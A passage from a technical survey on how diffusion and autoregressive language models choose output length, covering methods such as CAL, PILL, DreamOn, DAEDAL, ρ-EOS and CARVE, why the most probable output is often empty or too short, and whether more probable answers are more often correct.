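| CAL from 16 | 9.06 | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| CAL from 32 | 24.13 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| PILL | 2.50 | 45% | 78% | 86% |

The average reference length is 9.5 tokens, so a search that starts at 32 tokens begins about 22.5 tokens too long. CAL finishes 24.1 tokens from the reference length, no closer than it began. This fits the averaged curve, in which random fluctuations hide the peak beyond about ten tokens. A search that stops after four failures has no signal to follow there.

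Even so, the model's answers passed the tests on about half of the tasks from this start (50.8% in the same researchers' rerun). The model presumably filled much of the surplus space with harmless text, as it did with the extra line break in the worked case. A large error in length therefore doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

These numbers measure how well CAL's local search finds the reference length, and the peak itself could be more or less accurate. CAL may miss the reference length because its search never reaches it, or because it reaches it but another length scores higher. Computing the corrected confidence at every length up to some limit and finding the maximum would separate the two cases, with only one run of the network per length. Liu and colleagues define their goal as this maximum, but they report results only for the local search, as do Xu and colleagues. It therefore appears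 to be an open question how often the corrected confidence is highest at the reference length.

Some indirect evidence suggests that both kinds of failure occur. Starting from a length of 8 with a tolerance of 4, CAL always tests every length from 4 to 12. If most of the single-line tasks have a reference length in that range, which is plausible given the average of 9.5, then CAL tested the right length in most tasks and still ended more than one token away in 44% of them, so another length must have scored higher in some of these tasks.

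A full search might also introduce errors that a local search avoids. The highest possible corrected score rises with length, so a long gap that the model could fill with high confidence, for instance with repeated text, might outscore the reference length. Starting near typical lengths keeps CAL away from such gaps by giving it a rough estimate of the correct length in advance.

### Predicting the length from a hidden state

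PILL (Probing-based InfiLling with preset-Length-free decoding) predicts the length instead of searching for it. Xu and colleagues put a single mask between the prefix and the suffix and ran the model once. They took the hidden state at the mask, which is the list of numbers the network computes for a position before turning it into a prediction. They added the averaged hidden states of the last four prefix tokens and the first four suffix tokens to it.

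The probe, a small three-layer network, turns these numbers into a length. It estimates the logarithm of the length, which keeps the result positive and stops a few very long gaps from dominating the training. Xu and colleagues trained one probe for each language model on 196,000 pieces of code and web text, each with a section of known length removed. They left the language models unchanged.

The probe's mean error was 2.50 tokens, lower than CAL's from any starting length. When CAL started at four or eight tokens, it was within one token of the correct length more often than the probe, so the peak is the more precise signal when a search begins close to it. The probe was exactly right less often than CAL but made far fewer large errors.

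Unlike first-step confidence, the probe is trained on the lengths of real gaps, so it can learn which lengths are common in which surroundings. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from its own training data rather than from information about length already present in the language model. Performance rose steadily as Xu and colleagues read the hidden state from deeper layers, which suggests that the language model's processing adds information beyond the words next to the gap. But the probe needed a fair amount of data to extract the length. PILL's Pass@1 was 59.2% with 1,000 training examples, below CAL's average of 64.7% in the same tests, and rose to 68.0% with 10,000.

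### Choosing among candidates of different lengths

PILL tries several lengths because an error of one token can spoil a line of code. If the probe predicts ten tokens, the model fills gaps of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 tokens in parallel, and PILL uses a score from the same model to select one of the five candidates.

With $P$ for the prefix, $c_1, \dots, c_\ell$ for the candidate's tokens and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for a few tokens of the suffix, the score is:

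$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \log p(c_k \mid P, c_{<k}) \;+\; \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(s_t \mid P, c, s_{<t})$$

The first half is the mean log-probability of the candidate, read from left to right. The second half is high when the suffix follows naturally from the candidate. To get left-to-right probabilities from a diffusion model, Xu and colleagues added a mask for each token and let each mask see only the text before its token. A single run of the network scores all five candidates.

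Mask-Predict, a translation model that Ghazvininejad and colleagues published in 2019, already used its own probabilities to choose an output length. It filled in masked tokens over several rounds, much like today's diffusion models. It decoded a translation at each of several likely lengths and kept the one with the highest average log-probability.

Xu and colleagues compared their score with other ways of picking from the same kind of candidates. One of these, the perfect pick, uses the unit tests to find a working candidate whenever one exists.

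| Choice among the candidates | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 51.62% |
| Suffix half of the score only | 63.99% |
| Candidate of the predicted length, no score | 66.02% |
| Candidate half of the score only | 69.02% |
| Both halves | 71.35% |
| Perfect pick | 81.90% |

Choosing candidates by score is clearly better than choosing at random, but much of the improvement could come from rejecting candidates of the wrong length, which often contain broken code. A stricter baseline is to always choose the candidate of the predicted length, which requires no scoring and passes 66.0% of the time. Choosing by score adds 5.3 points to that rate, and a perfect choice would add 15.9, so the model's own probabilities achieve about a third of the gain possible from the extra candidates.

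In 10.6% of the tasks, at least one of the five candidates worked, but selecting by score picked a broken one. Model confidence did not peak at a correct answer in these tasks, even under favourable conditions, with only five candidates and lengths that differed by at most four tokens.

The gap between PILL's choice and the perfect pick grew with more candidates. With one candidate, both scored 66.0%. With nine, the perfect pick scored 84.0%, while PILL's choice scored only 70.1%, slightly less than with five. The extra lengths added more working answers, but also more wrong ones with high scores.

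An analysis of PILL's failures shows that the reference length and correctness are only loosely connected. In 24.3% of tasks, the reference length was not among the five candidates, but in a large part of these another candidate passed the tests. For the reported figures to add up, this must have happened in 10.2% of all tasks. In another 3.6% of all tasks, the reference length was among the candidates but none of them passed.

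PILL's advantage over CAL also depends on whether one compares it with CAL's average across starting lengths or with CAL's best start. PILL's 71.35% is higher than CAL's average of 64.74% over four starts, but lower than the 73.48% from CAL's best start, eight tokens. CAL's best start was also ahead on the multi-line tasks, with 31.6% to PILL's 28.2%. On the four other code benchmarks, PILL beat CAL's best start by 0.3 to 2 points. A user would not know the best start beforehand, and it ranged from 8 to 32 tokens across the benchmarks. PILL is also faster than CAL, taking 1.18 seconds per single-line task compared with 2.13, and slightly slower than a fixed gap, which takes 1.10.

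### Training the model to change the length

DreamOn, the method of Wu and colleagues, avoids choosing a length beforehand by teaching the model to correct a wrong one. To make the training data, they took about 110,000 Python solutions and removed a section from each, leaving a gap for the model to fill. Within the removed section, they merged some neighbouring tokens into "expand" tokens, which make the gap grow, and at the end of the section they added up to 64 "delete" tokens, which make it shrink. The model learned to predict both kinds just as it did ordinary tokens.

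Across starting gaps of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, the method raised DreamCoder's average Pass@1 on the single-line tasks from 55.3% to 90.8%, and Pass@1 was between 88.7% and 92.1% for every starting length. Removing either special token lowered the average, to 67.4% without "delete" and 73.4% without "expand". On the multi-line tasks, the method raised the average from 26.0% to 57.1%.

The improvement seems to come almost entirely from getting the length right. When both models received the reference length, the original DreamCoder passed 93.3% of the single-line tasks and the retrained one passed 91.6%, so the extra training had not made the model better at writing the missing code. It had only made the results nearly independent of the starting length. Even with the reference length, the retrained model failed about 8% of the tasks.

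Wu and colleagues also found a shortcut that uses a single prediction to set the length. If the model predicts "delete" at some position and only masks follow, DreamOn removes all of those masks at once, so the "delete" token works much like the end-of-text token in an autoregressive model. The shortcut made generation 2.1 times as fast and raised average Pass@1 by 0.6 points.

This training carries over less well to prose. When Xu and colleagues tested DreamOn on filling gaps in Wikipedia articles, its BLEU-2 score varied from 17.4 to 21.3 depending on the starting length. PILL, whose probe was also trained only on code, scored 23.7.

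### Answers with no text after them

When a model answers a question, no suffix shows where the answer must end. But LLaDA learned to fill unused positions with end-of-text tokens, so its predictions of that token indicate where it would stop. There is usually no reference length to compare with either, so researchers judge these methods by how many answers are right and how much computation they save.

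One approach reads the length before generation begins. Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, ran LLaDA once on a long row of masks and recorded the probability $\phi_j$ of an end-of-text token at each position $j$. They estimated the chance that the answer has ended by position $\ell$ as:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} (1 - \phi_j)$$

Their method, SmartCrop, cuts off the remaining masks at the first position where this passes a threshold such as 0.9. At 0.9, it reduced computation by 50% on GSM8K and 37% on HumanEval, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on either. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about things like format and word count, it reduced computation by 98%, and accuracy rose from 48.0% to 54.6%. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly treats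 length as how long a text "survives" before its end token, and reports generation up to seven times as fast with the same accuracy.

The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the positions were independent, but they are not. If every position had only a 1% chance of holding an end token, the estimate would pass 0.9 at position 230, even though no position stood out as a likely end. The formula can therefore set a workable limit on space, but it does not measure the right length.

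*Beyond Fixed* introduced DAEDAL, which starts with a short space of 64 masks and adds more as needed. It runs the model once and averages the probability of the end-of-text token over the last 32 positions. If the average is below a threshold, the model is still using the end of the space for content, so DAEDAL adds eight masks and tests again. Once generation starts, it can also insert masks where the model is least confident, if end-token confidence is still low.

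The evidence for this signal comes from comparing problems that LLaDA solved within 128 tokens with problems it solved only when it had much more space. In a first prediction on 128 masks, end-token confidence was higher for the first group. So the model's predictions contain information about whether the space will be enough before it has written anything.

In the original tests, DAEDAL answered 85.8% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 83.8% for the best of six fixed lengths, and used an average of 363 tokens instead of 1,024. Two later papers retested it and found smaller gains or none. The table shows the average accuracy of instruction-tuned LLaDA on four benchmarks, two in mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and two in programming (MBPP and HumanEval).

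| Tests | Fixed length | DAEDAL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAEDAL tests | 52.1% | 54.8% | |
| ρ-EOS tests | 52.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% (ρ-EOS) |
| CARVE tests | 52.7% | 53.4% | 53.2% (CARVE) |

The first two rows use the fixed length with the best average, and the third uses a preset length for each benchmark. The differences are small in every row. Too much space does little harm when the model can fill it with end tokens, so a better estimate of length can improve accuracy only slightly over a generous fixed length. Its main benefit is speed. The model can't pad a gap before a suffix this way, so the length matters much more there. DAEDAL works badly for infilling for the same reason. Liu and colleagues had to leave out its first stage, and the rest did no better on average than a fixed length.

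*ρ-EOS* (Yang, Jiang and Shao, 2026) describes a method that can both add and remove space, whereas DAEDAL can only add it. At each step, the method calculates ρ, the share of remaining masks for which the end-of-text token is the most likely prediction. If ρ is below 0.4, the method adds masks at the end, and if ρ is above 0.8, it removes some. The further ρ is outside this range, the more masks it adds or removes. On GSM8K, a test took 8,238 seconds with a fixed length of 1,024 tokens, 1,090 seconds with DAEDAL and 823 seconds with ρ-EOS, all with an accuracy of about 84%.

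Yang and colleagues also compared the share of predicted end tokens with DAEDAL's signal, the confidence in those tokens. When they adjusted the length during generation, accuracy on GSM8K was 84.2% with the share and 73.7% with the confidence. They attribute the gap to a known flaw of these models, which give end tokens far too much confidence in the early steps. When they set the initial length before generation, as DAEDAL does, the results were almost equal (84.4% with the share and 84.6% with the confidence). On MBPP, the share's advantage was also small, at 0.6 to 2.2 points.

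*CARVE* (Bouhedja, Mohamed and Shang, 2026) addresses a different concern, that extra masks can disturb what the model was about to write. The method starts with half of the maximum length. At regular intervals, it inserts 16 masks next to the region where the model is least certain, runs the model again and compares the predictions before and after at every position that is still masked. It keeps the new masks only if the predictions have hardly changed on average, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

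CARVE raised the average over the four benchmarks by 0.5 to 1 point for three models, and cut computation by 15% to 49%. The stability check doesn't seem to account for much of this improvement. Stopping at the first end token, with the full length and no insertions, saved as much computation as CARVE and was as accurate as using a fixed length. For Dream, adding masks every time without a check gave 59.8%, compared with 59.7% for CARVE. Leaving out the check lowered the average for the two LLaDA models by 0.5 and 0.8 points, but it also removed the extra run of the network on the enlarged space, so the model chose its next tokens from older predictions. When Bouhedja and colleagues kept that run and loosened the threshold until the check accepted nearly every insertion, average accuracy for LLaDA's instruction-tuned version stayed about the same.

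## Why the most probable output is often too short

An autoregressive model assigns a sequence probability to every complete output of any length, so one way to choose the length is to take the model's mode, the output with the highest sequence probability. In 2019, two researchers computed the modes of a translation model for a whole test set, and more than half contained no words.

### An exact search for the mode

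Translation systems of that time mostly used beam search, which builds outputs from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. It is fast, but it can discard the beginning of the most probable output. Checking every output is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

There is probably no fast way to find the most probable output, or mode, of every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The proof uses a model that writes $m$ random bits, stops if they solve a logic puzzle, and otherwise adds one more random bit. Each solution has probability $2^{-m}$ and every other output has half that, so finding the mode solves the puzzle.

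Real translation models are easier to search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) relies on the fact that these models never give a token a probability of exactly 1, so every added token lowers the probability of the sequence. Suppose beam search has already found a complete translation with probability 0.001. If a partial translation has dropped to 0.0009, all its continuations must score lower, so the search can discard them without examining them.

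The search follows one partial translation as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the probability threshold that the remaining candidates must exceed. It tries the end token first at each step, which often raises the threshold early. Once no unexplored candidate is above the threshold, the most probable translation found is certain to be the mode.

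Stahlberg and Byrne applied this to 2,169 English sentences that a Transformer model translated into German. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, and the beam search kept ten partial outputs.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
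| Beam | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search therefore worked well partly because it often failed to find the most probable output, or mode. Even with a beam of 100, it missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. The mode was empty most often for long source sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. Three other models also had empty modes, though a larger, carefully tuned Transformer had them for fewer sentences (25.8%).

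### How long translations lose

Each token lowers a translation's probability, so longer translations tend to be less probable. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) reports typical values. Its German-English model gave the tokens of a reference translation an average log-probability of −0.40, or a probability of about 0.67 per token. At that average, a 20-token translation has a log-probability of −8.0, or about 1 in 3,000. The empty translation averaged −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600, which makes it less probable than a 20-token translation but more probable than a 23-token one.

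Label smoothing, a common training technique that stops a model from becoming overconfident by reserving a little probability for wrong tokens, changes these values. It lowered the average log-probability per token to −0.51 and that of the empty translation to −9.41. The 20-token translation then scores −10.2, which is lower than the empty one. But label smoothing is only a small part of the problem. In a beam search that kept 512 partial outputs, 43% of translations were empty without it and 52.5% were empty with it.

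A long translation loses some probability to other good translations. If a sentence has a thousand equally good translations, even a perfect model can't give each of them a probability above 0.001. The empty output has no variants, so its probability isn't split this way.

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates the problem with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. At the first step, the model gives the end token a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. A full translation beats the empty one only if its token log-probabilities sum to more than −10.1, and the correct translation's total is already lower than that by the third step. To prefer the correct translation, the model would have had to account for the log-probability of the whole sentence when it set the probability of stopping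 immediately.

"Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation" attributes this bias toward short outputs to label bias, a weakness of models that generate text piece by piece. If a model gives a beginning too much probability, later steps can't reduce it, because the probabilities of all the possible continuations must add up to 1. In the paper's toy example, a model translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it chooses the noun. Suppose it gives "a" 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Three nouns can follow "a" (helicopter, chopper and whirlybird), so each phrase gets 0.2 if they share the probability equally. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and becomes the most probable output. An end token is the extreme case because nothing can follow it, so a short output keeps all the probability it had when the model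 ended it.

This also explains why a narrow beam helps. In the rowing example, 621 other tokens are more probable than the end token at the first step, so a beam of ten drops the empty translation immediately. When Murray and Chiang widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 for Russian-English translation, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

Shi and colleagues' model often produced empty translations even though they had removed all empty translations from its German-English training data. It should have learned that stopping immediately is among the least likely options. They attribute the problem to the end token, which is the same for sentences of every length. Learning that this token is likely after 15 or 25 words also raises its probability in positions where it never occurred. When they gave translations of each length their own end token, the log-probability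 of an empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. But the translations still had only 74% as many tokens as the references, so the preference for short outputs remained.

### Correcting the score

One remedy is to use the mean log-probability per token, which divides by length. Another, borrowed from older statistical translation systems, is to add a fixed reward $\gamma$ for each of the $T$ tokens:

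$$\log p(y \mid x) + \gamma T$$

Murray and Chiang learned the per-token reward from about a thousand example translations per language pair. For Russian-English, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on beam width. A reward of 0.64 nearly doubles an output's score for each token it contains. With a beam of 1,000, the reward raised BLEU from 3.7 to 25.7, while dividing by length instead raised it to 25.3.

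Like the bias curve for diffusion models, the reward is a correction estimated separately and added to the model's probabilities. A value tuned for one translation direction doesn't work well for another. The best value was about 0.4 for English-French and about 1.0 to 1.2 for French-English.

Correcting the score for length can produce outputs of the right length that still aren't the best text. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with log-probabilities divided by length, on only 48.3% of the sentences because this search takes much longer. On those sentences, the most probable outputs without the correction scored 27.2 BLEU and were 26% too short. Dividing by length brought the outputs to 1.03 times the reference length and raised the score to 36.4. Ordinary beam search without the correction scored 37.0.

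They also tried forbidding outputs with fewer than a quarter as many tokens as the source sentence. Under this constraint, the most probable output often had only 30% to 50% as many tokens as the source, so the model was biased toward short outputs in general, not just the empty one.

### How little the mode represents

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the single most likely sequence (the mode) is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting one of them is 13%. Looking only at the mode would therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the coin never lands tails.

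*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Samples nearly always come from the typical set, a huge collection of sequences that are each less likely than the single most probable sequence. As sequences get longer, probability spreads out much faster in text than in coin tosses. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the path that takes the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.0023 after seven steps and about 1 in $10^{37}$ after 100.

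Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue on these grounds that we can infer little about a translation model from an empty mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. Together, the samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average for text like the training data, but less than 1% for the Sinhala and Nepali test sets. In every test, the empty translation appeared for at most a third of the sentences, and for those sentences it appeared only about once in 1,000 samples.

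The lengths of the samples matched those of the reference translations reasonably well, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. So these models had learned how long translations should be, but the search for a high-probability output lost this information.

Every long text is rare, however, so rarity alone does not make an output bad. Eikema and Aziz also found that single samples did worse than beam search, averaging 22.4 against 28.6 across the test sets on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each sample with all the others and picks the one that is most similar to the rest on average. This rule does not pick an empty output, because an empty output resembles nothing else in the set. With 30 samples, the rule averaged 28.8, about the same as beam search, although it did worse for German and better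 for the other two languages.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding introduces its own length preference, which depends on the similarity measure. Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested it on German-French translation in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. The references averaged 20.2 tokens and plain samples 20.0, while the chosen translations averaged from 18.0 to 20.9 across measures.

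### Bad modes without any model error

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose that an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is noise, drawn equally from $M$ bad outputs. A perfect model reproduces these frequencies, giving each good output $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$. A bad output is the mode when

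$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, a bad output is the most probable one only if noise makes up more than $10/30$, or a third, of the examples. The abstract of a scientific paper could be written well in perhaps $2^{100}$ ways, so with 10 bad outputs the threshold falls to $10/(10 + 2^{100})$, or about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were noise, a perfect model's most probable output would be a bad abstract, even though sampling from the model would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

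The number of good outputs grows roughly exponentially with length, so with a fixed amount of noise, some bad output must eventually become more probable than any single good one. If there are ten bad outputs and two equally good choices for every word, noise in one example per million is enough to cause this at 24 words.

Only repetitive noise has this effect, and varied noise does the opposite. Yoshida and colleagues imagine taking perfect 100-word stories and giving each word a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. As with the biased coin, the mode is unlike a typical sample. It has no mistakes, whereas sampled stories contain ten on average and only 0.003% contain none. So the kind of errors in the data determines whether the mode is better or worse than a typical sample.

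Copied text is a realistic case of repetitive noise, since there is only one way to copy a sentence. Müller and Sennrich replaced some training translations with copies of the source. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search produced copies about half the time, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so less than 10% of the time.

The argument shows that even a model without errors can have bad modes, but real models clearly make errors too. Shi and colleagues' system gave a probability of about 1 in 12,000 to an output that never occurred in its training data. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned a model to finish short stories and found that its most probable output was empty for 28.7% of inputs. The story data were clean, and they attributed the empty outputs to behavior left over from the model's earlier training.

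### Empty modes in larger models

Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They reduced the memory needed for exact search and ran it on 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
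| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The averages are geometric means. Fine-tuning on complete responses made empty responses much rarer, but a response that appears once in hundreds of thousands of samples can still be the most probable one.

The pattern of empty modes supports the idea that when a prompt has many good outputs, the probability is split among them and each one gets little. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. In a Chinese-English translation model, empty modes became more common as source sentences got longer, because the probability of the best full translation fell faster than the probability of the empty output.

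The most probable output, or mode, was sometimes repetitive as well. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions. Dividing scores by length would not remove these outputs, since a copied prompt can be as long as a good response.

### The best output of a given length

If the most probable output is too short because outputs of different lengths are being compared, fixing the length should help. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of exactly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens. The 14-token reference translation of one Chinese headline is "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four".

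| Length | Log-probability | What the most probable output mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | nothing (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | four deaths |
| 6 | −9.77 | four deaths, described as killings |
| 8 | −10.37 | the deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | the deaths, the country and the bomb |
| 12 | −9.60 | the deaths, the country, the bombing and the tourist area |

The empty output was more probable than a series of sensible translations, each more complete than the last. The longest was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." For both translation and short stories, the best output was nearly always fluent and relevant when it was long enough.

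A length that doesn't suit the content can still produce a wrong answer. For a sentence saying that eight bodies had never been found, the best 8-token translation was "The remains of eight victims remained." With 10 tokens, it was "The remains of eight victims were never found." Too many tokens lead to padding. The best 8-token translation of another sentence was "Now I'm your family." With 12 tokens, the model put the same words between two hash signs. LLaDA's 8-token and 11-token versions of the missing Python line show the same two effects.

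In those two translations, sequence probability peaks at a length that suits the sentence. "Now I'm your family." has a probability of 0.08, while the most probable 10-token version, which adds "Well," at the start, has 0.0005. The reference translation is longer than the peak, at 14 tokens, because it is wordier. When there are few ways to say something, the most probable output can have a suitable length.

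Constraining the output length also improved the original German translations. On the subset of 48.3% of sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search scored 37.9 BLEU when restricted to the reference length, compared with 37.0 for beam search. It also scored 37.0 when restricted to the lengths beam search chose. So the small gain came from knowing the right length, and searching harder within a length added nothing measurable.

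One can write the probability of an output $y$ of length $L$ as two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(L \mid x) \cdot p(y \mid L, x)$$

An output's probability is the total probability of all outputs of its length multiplied by its share of that total. Suppose the output for some input has 20 tokens with probability 0.999 and is empty with probability 0.001, and that there are 10,000 equally likely 20-token outputs. Each of these has a probability of about 0.0001. The empty output is therefore the most probable output, even though the output is 999 times as likely to have 20 tokens as to be empty.

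A diffusion model filling a fixed gap models only the probability of the text given its length, so its most probable text is never compared with an empty one. This avoids the worst failure of autoregressive models but leaves the length undecided. First-step confidence, which is also biased towards short gaps, can fail in the same way as choosing the most probable output, since both favour lengths with few alternatives. An autoregressive model's distribution over lengths can be estimated by drawing many samples and counting their lengths. Eikema and Aziz's samples suggest that this works fairly well.

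The evidence that modes are good at a fixed length is limited, because the exact searches stopped at 12 tokens (longer ones took too long) and quality was judged largely by reading examples. Fixing the length would not have been enough for LLaMA-7B, because some of its bad modes are not short. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a classifier to steer beam search towards good responses. Its labels came from a separate reward model's scores, so the search relied on a measure of quality from outside LLaMA-7B. Human raters preferred the steered responses 55% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5%.

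### Images of a fixed size

Something similar happens with images, where length can't be the cause because all candidates are the same size. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this difference makes a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a typical animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

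Yet these models never generate such images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by distinguishing density from total probability. A likelihood for images is a density, or probability per unit of volume. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so a model can give them a very high density in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. Similarly, the mode of the coin tosses is the most probable single sequence but has almost none of the total probability.

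Diffusion models for images have the same kind of peak. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered these models towards high likelihood and got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never produced these images.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) found that image models gave simpler images a higher likelihood even when trained on a single image, the one to which a fully trained model had assigned the lowest likelihood. This suggests that the preference doesn't come just from seeing many simple images in training. For an autoregressive image model, the resulting ranking of test images correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking from full training. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why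 models favor simpler images, but they see a parallel in text, where highly likely strings are often repetitive or nearly meaningless.

### Searching for probable answers in newer models

Exact search has not scaled to larger models, so newer work relies on beam search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wider beams left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Shorter output is not always worse on such tasks. For several reasoning models, including R1 and QwQ-32B, shorter chains of reasoning were more often correct than longer ones at the same difficulty. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, this was true on easy problems, but longer chains did better on hard ones.

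Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give a reason unrelated to length for why wide beams fail. Any score is partly noise, so the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is that one wins because noise raised its score. By their analysis, the widest useful beam grows exponentially with $(\Delta/\sigma)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average advantage of correct paths over incorrect ones and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. When the models' own token probabilities guided the search, no beam width was better than keeping a single path. Much wider beams became useful when a separately trained model graded each step. PILL did slightly worse when it chose among nine candidates instead of five, which may be a mild case of the same effect.

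All of this concerns searches for the single most probable output, at the extreme end of the distribution. Zenn and Geiping examined a different question in 14 models, whether the more probable of two ordinary answers is more often right.

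## Whether more probable answers are more often correct

Zenn and Geiping found that, across different questions, a model's more probable answers are usually correct more often. But when a model answers the same question repeatedly, probability is a poor guide to which of its answers are correct.

They tested 14 models: four sizes of Qwen3, general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, and Olmo3, each as a base model and as a post-trained model (trained further to follow instructions). They generated answers with eight decoding methods (procedures for choosing tokens) on six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA (medical exam questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions, here on algebra, anatomy and astronomy) and IFEval. They then compared log-probability with correctness at four levels.

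| Comparison | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between questions | Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 different mathematics problems | More probable answers are usually right more often |
| Between settings of one method | Keeping the most probable of 32 samples instead of 8 | Probability nearly always rises, but accuracy falls about as often as it rises |
| Between methods | Beam search instead of ordinary sampling with little randomness | Higher probability does not reliably bring higher accuracy |
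| Between answers to one question | 32 answers to the same mathematics problem | Correlations centre on zero, except on MATH500 |

### Comparing different questions

For the first comparison, Zenn and Geiping sorted a model's answers by log-probability, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was almost perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. The other base models also tended to have negative correlations on IFEval. A base model was probably trained on little text that follows detailed instructions, so its most probable answer may ignore the requested format. Post-trained models had positive correlations on nearly every benchmark. The decoding method had little effect on the correlations.

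Average log-probability and accuracy can correlate almost perfectly across ten groups even when probability separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Suppose both rise in equal steps from group to group, with accuracy going from 45% to 55%. The correlation is then 1, but AUROC is only about 0.54 if answers within a group count as ties.

The link between an answer's probability and its correctness was stronger where models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and method, accuracy correlated with the strength of this link at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Results from the same benchmark cluster together, so this trend may partly reflect other differences between the benchmarks.

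### Why the link can vanish within one question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. Every answer to the easy question has a log-probability of −20, and every answer to the hard one has a log-probability of −60. Over all 20 answers, AUROC is 0.90, because most of the right answers belong to the easy question. But all the answers to the same question have the same log-probability, so using it to choose among them is no better than choosing at random.

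This is a general property of pooled scores. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the question. The covariance between correctness and log-probability is then a sum of two terms:

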